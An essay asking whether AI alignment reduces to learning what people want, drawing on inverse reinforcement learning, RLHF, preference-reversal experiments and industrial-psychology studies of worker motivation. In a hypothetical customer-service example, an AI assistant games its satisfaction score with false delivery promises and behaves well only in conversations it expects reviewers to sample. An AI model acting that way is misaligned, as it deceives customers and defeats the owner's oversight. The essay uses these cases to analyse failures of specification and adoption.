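# Whether AI alignment reduces to working out what people want, and what industrial psychology adds

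## What does it mean to say that alignment reduces to finding out what people want?

AI alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue what the people it acts for intend or value. *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) traces the phrase to about 2016, when researchers used it for worries about very capable future systems. It has since spread to the everyday work of making chatbots follow instructions. Some writers think the problem is much older than its name, because parents, employers and governments have always had to get others to act on their behalf. In their view, which is the reduction claim, the main difficulty is working out what people really want, and once we know that, the rest is engineering.

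If the claim is right, much of the relevant expertise already exists outside computer science. Industrial and organisational psychology (industrial psychology for short) studies how to select workers, how well they do their jobs, what motivates them and how to design those jobs. Its researchers have spent a century asking what workers want, what good work is, and why people do what others ask of them. We can test the claim against their results, which are a long record of people trying to direct other people.

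### From Wiener's warning to the call for social scientists

The usual starting point is a warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He wrote that if we use a machine whose action is so fast and irrevocable that we cannot step in before it has finished, we need to be certain that the aim we have given it is "the purpose which we really desire" and not a "colorful imitation" of it. One of his examples is a bottle factory run for maximum productivity. Its owner may go bankrupt with a stock of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

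Wiener's examples support the reduction claim less than his warning seems to when read alone. The warning suggests that once we find the true purpose, the machine will do the rest. But the bottle manufacturer already knows he wants a solvent business, and he still gave the machine a different goal. In the same article, Wiener compared intelligent machines with slaves. An owner wants a slave to be both clever and subservient, and Wiener argued that nobody can have both in full. That problem would remain even if the owner and the slave both understood the owner's purpose perfectly.

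The computer scientist Stuart Russell quoted Wiener's sentence in an essay for OpenMind as a description of failed value alignment, and made a research programme out of it. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) argued that a highly competent machine and people who specify their preferences imperfectly are enough to cause a catastrophe, even if the machine does not invent its own objectives. It does not follow that a perfect specification would make things go right, and Russell doubts that anyone will produce one.

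His remedy, set out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, is to leave the objective open. The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, which it is uncertain about at first and learns about from human behaviour. Formally, this is a two-player game in which the robot must maximise a payoff function that only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability distribution over possible payoff functions and updates it as the two interact. Russell does not expect the result to be one moral code for everybody, and in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* he denies that anyone he knows in the field plans to install a single universal set of values.

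In this scheme, nearly all of alignment reduces to finding out what people want, but only because the machine is assumed to have the right aim from the outset. Russell notes that the robot and the people it serves resemble an employee and an employer, except that "the robot has no interests of its own". Anyone who claims that alignment reduces to finding out what people want is assuming that engineers can build such a machine.

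Other writers say that people have always faced this problem. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI’s Deepest Dilemmas*, sees a precedent in raising children, in which caregivers bring up intelligent, autonomous beings who share their elders' values but can also revise or reject them. The publisher Tim O’Reilly (2023), in *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, sees one in corporations, which are under an overriding command to raise profits and whose human overseers hold stock options that reward them for doing so. Economists and lawyers have their own version, the principal–agent problem, in which a principal delegates to an agent who may not act in the principal's interests. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) and *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) both treat alignment as a problem of this kind.

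These precedents are good evidence that the problem is old, but they give little support to the claim that it reduces to knowing what people want. Parents of teenagers often know very well what they themselves want. So does the principal in the economist's textbook case, who still bears the costs of structuring and monitoring the agent's work because the agent has other goals. Gopnik even counts a child's ability to reject the family's values as an achievement of good care, whereas few firms would accept a customer-service system that could reject theirs. But she and O'Reilly also point to cases where people's wants really are unclear. Gopnik asks how a computer could work out what we want when we do not know ourselves, and O'Reilly blames many of the world's ills on the gap between the values people state and the choices they make.

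In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell make the fullest case for studying people. They break alignment into three subproblems: a satisfactory definition of human values, data about those values, and machine-learning algorithms that can learn reliably from the data and generalise. People cannot answer every question about their values accurately, because they have biases, lack expert knowledge, and face some questions that need more thought than anyone can give them. If they could, Irving and Askell reason, the only uncertainties left would be in the machine learning.

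Irving and Askell therefore propose experiments in which people play the part of the AI. They have in mind debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for rival answers to a question and a human judge picks the winner. In one informal trial with people, on a question in theoretical computer science, the lay judge misunderstood the question and took the lying expert for the honest one. A single informal trial proves little about judges in general, but it illustrates why Irving and Askell want careful experiments on the human side. They leave the machine side to other papers, though they never call it routine.

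### The claim as an argument

None of these writers asserts the reduction claim outright. A fair reconstruction of its strong form runs as follows:

1. An AI system is aligned if it pursues what the people it acts for want.
2. Once we know what they want, routine engineering can put it into a form that directs the system.
3. Once the system has that form, routine engineering can make the system pursue what the form describes.
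4. Therefore, apart from routine engineering, knowing what people want is sufficient for alignment.

In the weak form of the claim, finding out what people want is the hardest part of alignment, but directing the system and getting it to comply are also real research problems.

Different evidence bears on the two forms. The strong form is about what would follow if we knew what people want, so evidence that their wants are obscure, contradictory or unstable does not count against it. Refuting it requires a case in which everybody knew what the principal wanted and the machine did something else, for reasons that routine engineering could not fix. The weak form is a comparison of difficulty, and evidence that wants are obscure supports it. The pseudonymous blogger dynomight directly disagrees with the weak form and holds that the hard part is "making AI want to be nice to us" and that everything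 else is easier once somebody has managed that.

Whether alignment reduces to finding out what people want also depends on what alignment means. Jha and colleagues distinguish three ideals of alignment. Task reliability requires a system to do what we want it to do. By this standard, a chatbot that invents facts is misaligned, even though nobody doubted that its users want true ones. Social judiciousness concerns a system's effects on society. A recommender system can do exactly what its designers want and still fail by this standard, so the open question is whose wants count. Takeover avoidance concerns very capable systems whose actual objectives may differ from those their designers intended or specified. The strong form of the reduction claim is least plausible here, because the worry remains even when the designers have the right goal in mind.

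### Discovery, specification and adoption

The premises suggest dividing alignment into three tasks. Discovery is finding out what people want. Specification is putting those wants into a form that can be used to direct, train or judge an agent. Adoption is getting the agent to pursue what its principal specified, even when nobody checks. The distinction between specification and adoption is familiar in the field. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024), a review of over 400 papers, calls these two tasks outer and inner alignment.

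Suppose a small mail-order firm uses an AI assistant to answer customers' messages, and the owner has told it to keep customers happy.

Discovery can fail while the other two tasks succeed if the assistant does what the owner asked but nobody, including her, has found out what she wants. Suppose she explains at length that by happy customers she means fast, friendly answers and generous refunds. The explanation reaches the system intact, and the assistant pursues it faithfully. After a few months she finds that she has been paying refunds to people who abuse them, and that her longest-standing customers care less about speed than about reaching someone who remembers their last order.

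Now suppose she does know what she wants. She still needs something to train and judge the assistant by, and she chooses the score that customers give at the end of each conversation. In training, promises of early delivery raise the score, because customers fill in the form before the parcel turns out to be late. The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what she wants, and the false promises are reward hacking, scoring well on a measure in ways its designers did not intend. This is a failure of specification, because she had already discovered what she wanted.

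In the final case, the standard is also sound. Two experienced colleagues read a sample of conversations and judge them by everything the owner cares about. The assistant behaves impeccably in conversations that show signs of being in the sample, but in the others it closes the complaint as fast as it can. More interviews with the owner or a better description of good service would not help, because the assistant is not pursuing what the description contains. Such failures are one reason the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defines alignment by what a system is trying to do.

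Real specification failures are common, and many are small. In Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* (2022), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a programmer who wanted his Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, to stop bumping into furniture. He connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and penalised collisions of the front bumper, and the machine started driving backwards. No study of the programmer's desires would have prevented this, but a sensor at the back would have, so a defender of the strong form can reply that he did routine engineering badly. The case shows that someone can know what he wants and still fail to specify it, but it doesn't show that competent people would keep failing.

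These tasks overlap in practice. The owner of the mail-order firm, for example, may learn what she wants only by seeing the results of using the customer score. The essay *The Problem With the Word ‘Alignment’* criticizes the assumption that the technical problem of aligning an AI to a goal is fully separate from the problem of choosing the goal. But each task can fail even when the others succeed, and that is enough separation to test the reduction claim.

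In many current systems, all three tasks depend on a single number, the reward. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a reward, and changes so as to receive more. In an Atari game, the reward can be the points on the screen. Nobody has a formula for a helpful reply, so developers learn one from people's judgements, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare outputs and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the main system then trains to score well with it. Mitchell's column describes how researchers taught robots to do backflips in much this way, with people watching short clips of the attempts and choosing the one that looked best. The comparisons help discover what people want, the reward model specifies it, and the last round of training has to make the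 system adopt it. But the reward tracks predicted approval, which is a proxy for what people want. Irving and Askell warn that a system that learns from people's judgements may have no concept of truth beyond the answers people rate highest. A true answer and a plausible falsehood then earn the same reward whenever the judges cannot tell them apart.

### What "want" can mean

The word "want" has so far had several meanings at once. The definitions below largely follow the list of alignment goals in the review by Shen and colleagues, and the office examples are illustrations.

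| Sense of "want" | Meaning | What the office assistant would do |
|---|---|---|
| Stated preference | What people say they want | Follow the owner's instructions, or what she evidently meant by them |
| Revealed preference | What their choices suggest they want | Copy her habit of answering the largest accounts first |
| Informed preference | What they would want if they knew more and reasoned better | Give the refunds she would approve after studying a year of accounts |
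| Interests | What is good for them | Protect the firm, if need be from her generosity |
| Moral values | What people ought to do, by the standards of a person or a society | Tell a customer that the product will not suit him |

Each sense has its own problem. People state intentions that are misinformed or harmful. Their choices can reveal a preference for things that hurt them. For example, Gopnik would rather write her column than scroll through bad news, but she scrolls anyway. To find informed preferences, researchers must correct the preferences they observe, which Shen and colleagues say makes the approach "no longer strictly empiricist". A profitable theft may be in a person's interests. Someone has to decide which moral values to use and who selects them, although the philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that moral values are still the best aim available.

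The premise that an aligned system pursues what people want depends on what "want" means. Researchers can collect stated and revealed preferences, but a system that satisfied them perfectly might serve people badly. Informed preferences and moral values come closer to what most people would accept as success, but surveys and records of choices cannot supply them, because someone must first decide what counts as better reasoning. Irving and Askell combine the two kinds when they define human values roughly as whatever causes people to choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection". Anyone who relies on surveys to show that wants are discoverable, and on ideal reflection to show that discovering them is enough, is using "want" in two different senses.

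### Workers as people with wants and as agents

Industrial psychology has material on all three tasks, but the workers in its studies do not always play the same role in the comparison with AI. *Give Me a Choice* (2024), on what happens to people at work when AI support restricts their choices, draws on research in which psychologists study what workers want and need. Meta-analyses in that literature relate autonomy to motivation, a sense of meaning and job satisfaction. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) draws on research in which workers are agents whom somebody directs. It takes findings about how organisations shape their members' motivation and conduct, for instance by scheduling reinforcement and punishment, and applies them to AI agents.

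Comparing the two papers suggests a rule that appears in neither. Research on what workers want bears on discovery, because it shows how much questions and observation can reveal about what anyone wants. Here the worker corresponds to the owner of the mail-order firm, and the psychologist trying to understand the worker corresponds to the AI system. Research on how employers define, measure and obtain good work bears on specification and adoption, and there the worker corresponds to the assistant.

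The comparison fails if we confuse the roles, as the findings on autonomy show. Employees value autonomy, which is a fact about human wants. The owner should consider it if the assistant starts to take decisions away from her staff, but it is no reason to give the assistant more freedom. *Give Me a Choice* also cites evidence that autonomy can improve performance and effort, which does concern workers as agents. But that effect may depend on needs that people bring to their jobs, so we can't assume it applies to a language model without separate evidence. The opposite mistake is to assume that psychologists must know how to make an agent do what its principal wants because they have studied what workers want for a century. An employer can learn from a survey that her staff would like more varied work and still not know how to get invoices sent on time.

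## Can what people want be inferred from what they do and say?

We can't observe what people want directly, so we have to infer it, starting from what they do and say. Industrial psychologists have used both, in surveys of workers and in policy capturing, which uses many of a person's judgements to infer how much weight that person gives each factor. AI researchers started with behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and newer methods still face the main difficulty they met.

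### From behaviour to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by starting with behaviour and looking for a reward that would explain it. It usually models the world as a Markov decision process, in which a person chooses an action in each state, and the state and action together determine how likely each next state is. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and a reward function R gives a number to each action in each state. The observer knows the person's policy and searches for a reward function under which no other policy would do better.

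Any behavior is consistent with many reward functions. Suppose an AI assistant watches the owner of the mail-order firm handle complaints, and she refunds small orders at once but investigates large ones. She may want to save time, keep customers or look generous, and any of these could make her policy the best one available. A reward of zero for everything would also fit, because every policy would then be equally good.

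Many reward functions can fit the same observed policy, a problem Ng and Russell call degeneracy. As a rule of thumb, they suggested choosing a reward function that makes the observed policy better than the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. This rule excludes a reward of zero, and computers can apply it efficiently. But it is only a convenience, since what the person really wants may make her policy only slightly better than the next best one.

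Some of the ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward or adding ten to each doesn't change the order of preference. Observing people in more varied situations removes some of the rest, because two motives that lead to the same refund in December may lead to different ones in a slow month. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed that observers can recover the reward if they see the same person act in sufficiently different environments, or with two different degrees of patience about later rewards. Their proof relies heavily on the assumption that the person's choices follow a particular model of noise.

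### Strong wants and careful choices

People do not pick their best option every time. The standard way to allow for this is to suppose that they pick better options more often:

P(a) = exp(βR(a)) / Σ exp(βR(a′))

P(a) is the probability of choosing option a, and the sum runs over all the options. The number β measures how reliably the person's choices follow their wants. The person chooses at random when β is zero and almost always takes the best option when β is very large.

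With only two options, A and B, the formula becomes

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[R(A) − R(B)]))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which developers use to train the reward model in RLHF. The reward model scores two outputs, the formula turns the difference between their scores into a predicted probability, and training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made. Developers usually leave β out, which is the same as setting it to one for everybody.

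Suppose the owner compares pairs of draft replies and picks the warmer one 73% of the time. The formula gives 73% when β times the difference in reward is about 1. She might care a lot about warmth but skim the drafts (a difference of 10 and a β of 0.1), or hardly care but read every word (a difference of 0.1 and a β of 10). More comparisons would make the 73% estimate more precise, but they could not show which explanation is true.

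If we assume that she is equally careful throughout, we can at least compare her wants with each other. If she picks the more accurate reply 88% of the time, β times the difference is about 2, so accuracy matters to her twice as much as warmth. But people are seldom equally careful. Long technical answers are harder to judge than short ones, so a reward model could learn that people care less about accuracy in long answers when they are just worse at spotting errors in them.

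We could add a payment to the option she likes less and raise it until she picks each option half the time. The two options would then be worth the same to her, whatever β is, so the payment would measure how strong her preference was. This works only if the values people express in money agree with the ones they express by choosing.

### Wants and mistakes

The noise model also assumes that mistakes are random. Many human mistakes are systematic, and an observer who expects random ones will conclude that a person who makes the same mistake every day wants the result. Researchers can build biases such as impatience into the model if they know which ones to expect. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could infer without assuming any particular pattern of error.

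They gave their imaginary observer every advantage, including perfect knowledge of the environment and of what the person would do in every state. They described the person by two things. One is a reward function. The other is a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy and so contains all the person's rationality and all the person's biases. The observer has to split the known policy into these two parts, and at least three kinds of split always fit:

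- The owner wants loyal customers, and she is good at getting what she wants. She pays refunds because they keep customers loyal.
- She wants to drive customers away, and she is so perfectly bad at getting what she wants that she always does the opposite of what would achieve it.
- She wants nothing. Paying refunds is a fixed habit, and she would do it whatever her reward function was.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any policy, given a suitable planner. For example, if a planner p with reward R produces a policy, so does the reversed planner −p with reward −R, and so does a planner that ignores rewards. Watching for longer does not help, because all three accounts predict the same acts in every situation, including unobserved ones. A machine that acts on its best guess about the reward therefore has no useful guarantee of doing well. Whatever it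 does, some reward function that fits the evidence makes its shortfall at least half the greatest possible.

Scientists usually prefer the simplest of several theories that fit the data. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this remedy using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that describes an object. Every account that fits must reproduce the policy, so none can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. The habit account adds almost nothing to that description, so it is among the simplest available.

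A realistic account needs much more detail, because it has to state the size of each bias. One of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes what people will pay. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of a person would have to include such details. They argue that realistic accounts are therefore more complex than the absurd ones, but they offer this as a conjecture, since nobody has a formal definition of a realistic account.

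Their other result does not need the conjecture. A programmer can turn the first account of the owner into the second by adding just two minus signs. The accounts are almost equally simple in any ordinary programming language, so preferring the simpler one cannot distinguish what she wants from its exact opposite.

Speaking is also behaviour, so inferring what people want from what they say raises the same problem. The owner says she wants loyal customers, but that is consistent with the second account if she is as bad at describing her wants as she is at satisfying them. To use her statement as evidence, we have to assume that she means it and that she knows what she wants.

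### What shared assumptions can settle

Nobody would believe the second account of the owner, and a natural reply is that we know a good deal about people before we start watching them. Armstrong and Mindermann agree. People constantly judge each other's wants and mistakes, and their judgements often match, so they must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and do not come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) similarly describes everyday mind-reading as a form of inverse reinforcement learning, in which people infer goals from what others do and say. Russell proposes a robot that learns its user's payoffs by watching the user, and it would need assumptions of this kind too.

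*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) includes a small test that suggests how far people share them. Three annotators read what an invented user used to prefer, then a conversation about an event in that user's life, such as a career change. They then chose which of five preferences the user would hold now. At least two annotators chose the answer the designers had recorded on 87% of the 60 items, and all three did on 70%. A language model had written the recorded answers, so the test measures agreement, not truth, but the reply needs this sort of agreement.

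Shared assumptions are enough to rule out the owner who is always wrong and the one who wants nothing. They help much less when an action could plausibly reflect either a want or a mistake, and those are the cases people argue about in ordinary life. For example, an owner who gives a large refund to a customer who shouts may be generous, or she may have lost her nerve. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study they cite, people disagreed about which answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles was rational, and some changed their minds when an experimenter argued for the other side.

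Inferring what people want from their behaviour requires assumptions, even with better statistics. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports on language models that played strategic games after being told what to value. Estimating the players' preferences together with their decision errors predicted new choices better than assuming that they planned perfectly, and a model fitted to one game had some predictive value in others. Different instructions led to broadly different estimated priorities, although the exact weights varied from game to game. These results are encouraging for efforts to separate wants from errors, but the players were not people. Predictive accuracy also cannot favour a realistic account over one that reverses both the preferences and how the player pursues them, because the two make the same predictions.

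Discovering what people want therefore takes more than collecting data. Somebody has to decide what counts as a mistake, and anyone who decides differently will infer different wants from the same behaviour. This supports the weak form of the reduction claim but doesn't affect the strong form.

### Preferences that people form when asked

So far we have assumed that the owner has definite wants and the observer has to find them. But psychologists have good evidence that people sometimes have no settled preference until they are asked for one. The classic experiments are in Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971).

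Participants saw pairs of bets that were worth about the same on average. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Participants first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and put a price on each. If both answers came from a single set of values, people would put the higher price on the bet they had chosen.

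They very often did the opposite. Each percentage below is a share of the cases in which people had made the choice named at the top of its column, calculated from the proportions Lichtenstein and Slovic report.

| Experiment | After choosing the safer bet, priced the long shot higher | After choosing the long shot, priced the safer bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| 173 students, imaginary bets, selling prices | 83% | 6% |
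| 66 students, imaginary bets, buying prices | 51% | 27% |
| 14 students, bets played for money, selling prices | 56% | 11% |

The third experiment was meant to prevent careless answers. Each student took part alone, made every choice and set every price three times, and heard his earlier answers before giving the final one.

Lichtenstein and Slovic also checked whether random errors could explain the results. They assumed that participants truly preferred the safer bet with some probability p, the same in both tasks, and that they sometimes gave the wrong answer, at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. To fit the first, second and third experiments, p(1 − p) would have to be 0.295, 0.315 and 0.27, but it can never exceed 0.25. So random errors around one stable preference do not produce this pattern, however frequent they are.

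Their explanation is that the two questions lead people to think about the bets differently. Someone who sets a price starts from the amount to win and adjusts it downwards, usually by too little, so long shots get high prices. Someone who chooses between two bets has no such starting point. The second experiment used 49 pairs of bets, enough to check this, and found that only the prices were related to the size of the possible wins and only the choices to the size of the possible losses.

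One student interviewed by Lichtenstein and Slovic, for example, chose a 35-in-36 chance of winning 400 points over an 11-in-36 chance of winning 1,600 all three times he was asked. Yet he priced the second bet higher each time, at 500, 650 and then 550 points, compared with 400 for the first. If he stood by his last prices, an experimenter could sell him the second bet for 550 points, swap it for the first, which he preferred, and buy that back for 400. The experimenter would gain 150 points and could then repeat the cycle.

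The experimenters explained this kind of trap to some of the 11 students they interviewed after the third experiment. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed one only after hearing about the trap, and two refused to change anything. The nine revisions do not show that one of a student's two answers had been his real preference all along, though a defender of informed preferences can point to them. The interviewer was pushing the students towards consistency, and a student can become consistent by changing either answer.

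Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, also found the effect outside the laboratory, among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, for bets with negative as well as positive average value. It undermines the use of money to measure how strongly people want something, because a person can put a higher price on one bet and still choose the other. The bets in each pair were nearly equal in value, though, and people may well have firm preferences between options that differ more.

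Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this research to AI training in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They draw on Slovic's later argument (1995) that people do not have a complete ranking of options in mind and instead build preferences on the spot from whatever seems relevant. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish these constructed preferences from non-attitudes, which are answers people give when they have no opinion. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that people who were asked the same question months apart gave practically random answers on several political issues.

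The 73% figure could also reflect where the replies appear on the screen. A rater who always picks the top reply will choose A over B 73% of the time if A is at the top 73% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, those choices would count as a moderate preference for A. Repeating the question with the order changed would expose this rater, but it would not reveal that two raters understand "helpful" differently, one as informative and the other as emotionally supportive, because each could be perfectly consistent.

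Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two collections of human ratings. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. These shifts are large enough to matter to developers, but they don't show that the remaining raters were nearer the truth. A rater who sees two good sides to a question may also give different answers on different days. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons, especially those in which one reply is clearly better, probably reflect stable preferences.

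When people construct a preference in response to a question, their answer depends on how the question is asked, so choosing how to ask it partly determines the answer. The claim that alignment reduces to working out what people want depends on there being a fact about what they want, and on our being able to find it out. That seems safe for the owner's wish to stay in business, but much less so for her view of whether a joke in a reply was slightly inappropriate.

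### How well language models infer what people want

Language models are trained on enormous amounts of human writing, so they may have picked up many of the assumptions people use to interpret each other. Research from 2026 found mixed results on how well the models apply those assumptions to individuals.

HorizonBench, which the annotators helped to check, tests whether models can detect changes in a user's preferences. It contains 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with about six months of conversations. A user might like long philosophical discussions, then become a chief executive and start to prefer direct advice without ever saying so. The model must choose which of five replies suits the user now. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 52.8% of the time, and ten did worse than random guessing.

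The scores exaggerate the weakness, because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without the conversations. The pattern of errors is more useful. Of the wrong answers, 29% matched the user's old preference, compared with the 25% expected if wrong answers were spread evenly. The models were also, on average, 2.7 percentage points less accurate on preferences that had changed than on those that had not. Both effects are real but small, so most of the wrong answers must have had another cause.

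Li and colleagues also gave two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, only the relevant conversations for 200 questions. Astra scored 27% and Argon 58% when they had to infer the change from events. When the user added one sentence stating the change, their scores rose by 22 and 11 points, though Astra was still right only about half the time.

Alongside the benchmark, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks and found that the simulated users changed their minds about as often as these people did. Participants rated their preferences before and after something they had planned to do. Large changes in several related preferences followed about 17.5% of 470 such events. An assistant that correctly learns what its user wants in January may therefore be wrong by March.

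*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can judge replies by a particular user's preferences. The most accurate frontier model it tested stayed below 76% in every subject area. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) compares each user's ranking of language models with the ranking for all users together. With Bradley–Terry scores, the average correlation was only 0.04, so the overall ranking was almost no help in predicting an individual's. With Elo scores, the correlation was 0.43. The gap suggests that some of the disagreement comes from the scoring method rather than from differences in taste.

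Many researchers ask a language model to judge whether a reply suits a given user, because questions of tone and style have no answer to look up. *APM* (2026) reports that such judges give well-written replies high marks for fit whether or not they match the user. A high score for personalisation may therefore only mean that the model being tested writes well.

*From Weights to Words* (2026) describes a system that combines what people do with what they say. The system first identifies a small set of considerations that could explain people's choices in some area, then estimates how much each one matters to a given person, who can correct the estimate in ordinary language. In experiments with 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 people on films, these considerations predicted choices better than random sets of dimensions did. People's comments sometimes improved the predictions further, and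 consistently made people more willing to endorse the system's description of them. People who endorse a description have seen it and had the chance to object, which a reward model that learns only from choices doesn't offer, but they may also endorse it because it flatters them.

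## What did industrial psychologists learn when they studied what workers want?

An employer who wants to attract and keep good staff needs to know what they want from a job, and the obvious way to find out is to ask. By the 1940s, researchers were asking in several ways. Nealey's *Importance of Job Factors to Navy Personnel* lists some of them. Blum and Russ asked people to compare five features of work in pairs, Raube asked people to pick the five most important from a list of 71, and Clifford Jurgensen asked people to rank ten.

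Jurgensen collected rankings for about thirty years from more than 50,000 people who applied for jobs at a Minnesota gas company, and published the results in 1978. Applicants ranked ten features of a job: pay, benefits, security, advancement, hours, working conditions, the type of work, the company, the supervisor and their co-workers. Then they ranked the same features as they thought someone of their own age, sex and education would. Men ranked pay fifth on average for themselves and women ranked it seventh, but both groups ranked it first for people like them.

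The applicants were more or less describing each other, so the two sets of rankings can't both be right. If pay comes first for people like them, it should have come first in their own lists. The large sample shows precisely what applicants said, but if most people play down their interest in money, asking another 50,000 of them will give the same wrong answer.

A single company's applicants may also be unusual. In *Sex differences in preferences for job attributes revisited*, Brief, Rose and Aldag (1977) found no differences between men and women in how a representative sample of American adults had ranked five features of a job in 1974. So the difference in Jurgensen's data may have more to do with who applied to the gas company, and for which jobs, than with what men and women want in general.

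### What people think motivates others

The gap between what people say about themselves and what they say about others also appears outside the gas company. *On the Social Psychology of Agency Relationships* (Heath, 1999) cites a survey of 486 people preparing for the American law school admission test. 64% said they were going into law because it appealed to them intellectually or had always interested them. Only 12% thought the same of their peers, and 62% thought their peers were doing it for the money.

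Heath suspected that people in general have a mistaken theory of what motivates others. To test this, he asked 74 business students in Chicago to rank eight motives. Four were extrinsic, meaning outside the person and easy for others to check: pay, benefits, job security and praise from a manager. The other four were intrinsic: learning new things, developing skills, doing something worthwhile and feeling good about oneself. The students then predicted how three groups would rank the same motives on average: their classmates, the managers of a Citibank unit that answered customers' calls, and the unit's service staff. Heath offered $10 to any student whose predictions had an average correlation above 0.30 with the groups' actual rankings.

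Only 22% of the students ranked an extrinsic motive first for themselves, but 85% predicted that the service staff would. They expected the staff to rank pay first, but the staff ranked developing skills first and pay seventh out of eight. About half the students thought they would win the prize, but 12% did. If they had all assumed that everyone else shared their motives, 62% would have won.

One possible explanation is vanity, since people may claim the nobler motives for themselves. Heath asked 47 other students to rate how admirable each motive was. After he allowed for those ratings, the original students still thought that others cared more than they did about extrinsic rewards. He thinks outsiders can easily see pay and job security, while employees get used to them and stop noticing. Outsiders have more trouble seeing what is interesting about the work, especially if they would not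 enjoy it themselves. In another experiment, students exaggerated how much a classmate's motives differed from their own, and did so more when they disliked the classmate's job.

People make this error even about those they know well. At Citibank, 25 managers predicted how service staff on their own teams would answer, and they overestimated the importance of extrinsic motives even for employees they had picked out as unusually interested in things such as learning and helping customers. But some people make the error less than others. Pyke and Weisenberg describe an earlier study in which male students underestimated how much women cared about self-fulfilment at work and overestimated how much they cared about its physical features. The women judged the men much more accurately.

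### Who is wrong about pay?

Heath counted a prediction as accurate if it matched what the other group said about itself, and he accepts that a mismatch does not prove which side was wrong. He thinks the observers were wrong, partly because their task was to predict what people would say. A student who suspected that the service staff would play down their interest in pay could have allowed for that and won the $10. This is a good argument that the students predicted badly, but it doesn't show that the staff's answers were true, because a student could have been right about what motivated the staff and wrong about what they would admit.

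Rynes, Gerhart and Minette (2004), in *The importance of pay in employee motivation*, argue that pay matters more in what people do, including how they respond to incentives, than in what they say. They also discuss why managers might underestimate its importance. Heath compared managers' beliefs with what employees say, whereas Rynes and colleagues are concerned with what employees do, which is why their conclusions sound like opposites. A manager who thinks pay is the third most important thing to her staff may be overestimating its importance by Heath's standard and underestimating it by that of Rynes and colleagues.

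Both papers could be right, because people may understate how much they care about money and also overstate how much others do. That would explain Jurgensen's two rankings, but neither would be accurate. Rynes and colleagues add that the importance of pay varies by person and situation, so no single rank for it is correct.

These errors would affect an AI assistant trying to learn what the owner of the mail-order firm wants. If it asked her, she might say she cares most about her customers and hardly mention profit. If it asked her staff, they would probably say she puts profit first. Asking more staff members would not help much, because they probably share the same mistaken theory.

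### Asking for stories instead of reasons

Another approach is to infer what matters to people without asking them. Herzberg, Mausner and Snyderman observed in *The Motivation to Work* (1959) that someone asked by an old friend how he likes his job stops to consider the circumstances and how candid to be. His friends at work, however, can tell how he feels from the anecdotes and passing comments he makes without thinking about the question.

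Herzberg and his colleagues interviewed about 200 engineers and accountants around Pittsburgh and asked them to describe times when they had felt exceptionally good or bad about their jobs. They sorted the stories by what had caused the feeling. The good feelings came mostly from achievement, recognition, responsibility, advancement and the work itself, while the bad feelings came mostly from company policy, supervision, pay, working conditions and relations with other people.

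From this they developed the two-factor theory, which treats satisfaction and dissatisfaction as two separate scales. The things in the good stories, which they called motivators, can make people satisfied. They called the things in the bad stories hygiene factors, by analogy with public hygiene, which prevents disease but does not make anyone fit. Poor pay makes people dissatisfied, but on this theory raising it only removes the dissatisfaction, so an employer who wants satisfied staff has to change the work itself.

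The psychologist Victor Vroom pointed out in 1964 that the interviews could have produced this result even if the theory was false. People tend to take the credit when things go well and blame their circumstances when things go badly. They would therefore explain good times by their own achievement and responsibility, and bad times by company policy and supervision, so their stories would fall into Herzberg's two groups whatever the real causes were.

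Suppose the owner of the mail-order firm says that in her best month she chose the right products and her staff trusted her judgement, and that in her worst month the courier lost parcels and the bank was slow. The best month may also have depended on a courier who delivered everything on time, but she may have had no reason to think about him. An assistant that took her account at face value would miss this possibility and conclude that she wants to make more decisions herself, and that better couriers could make her less annoyed but not more pleased.

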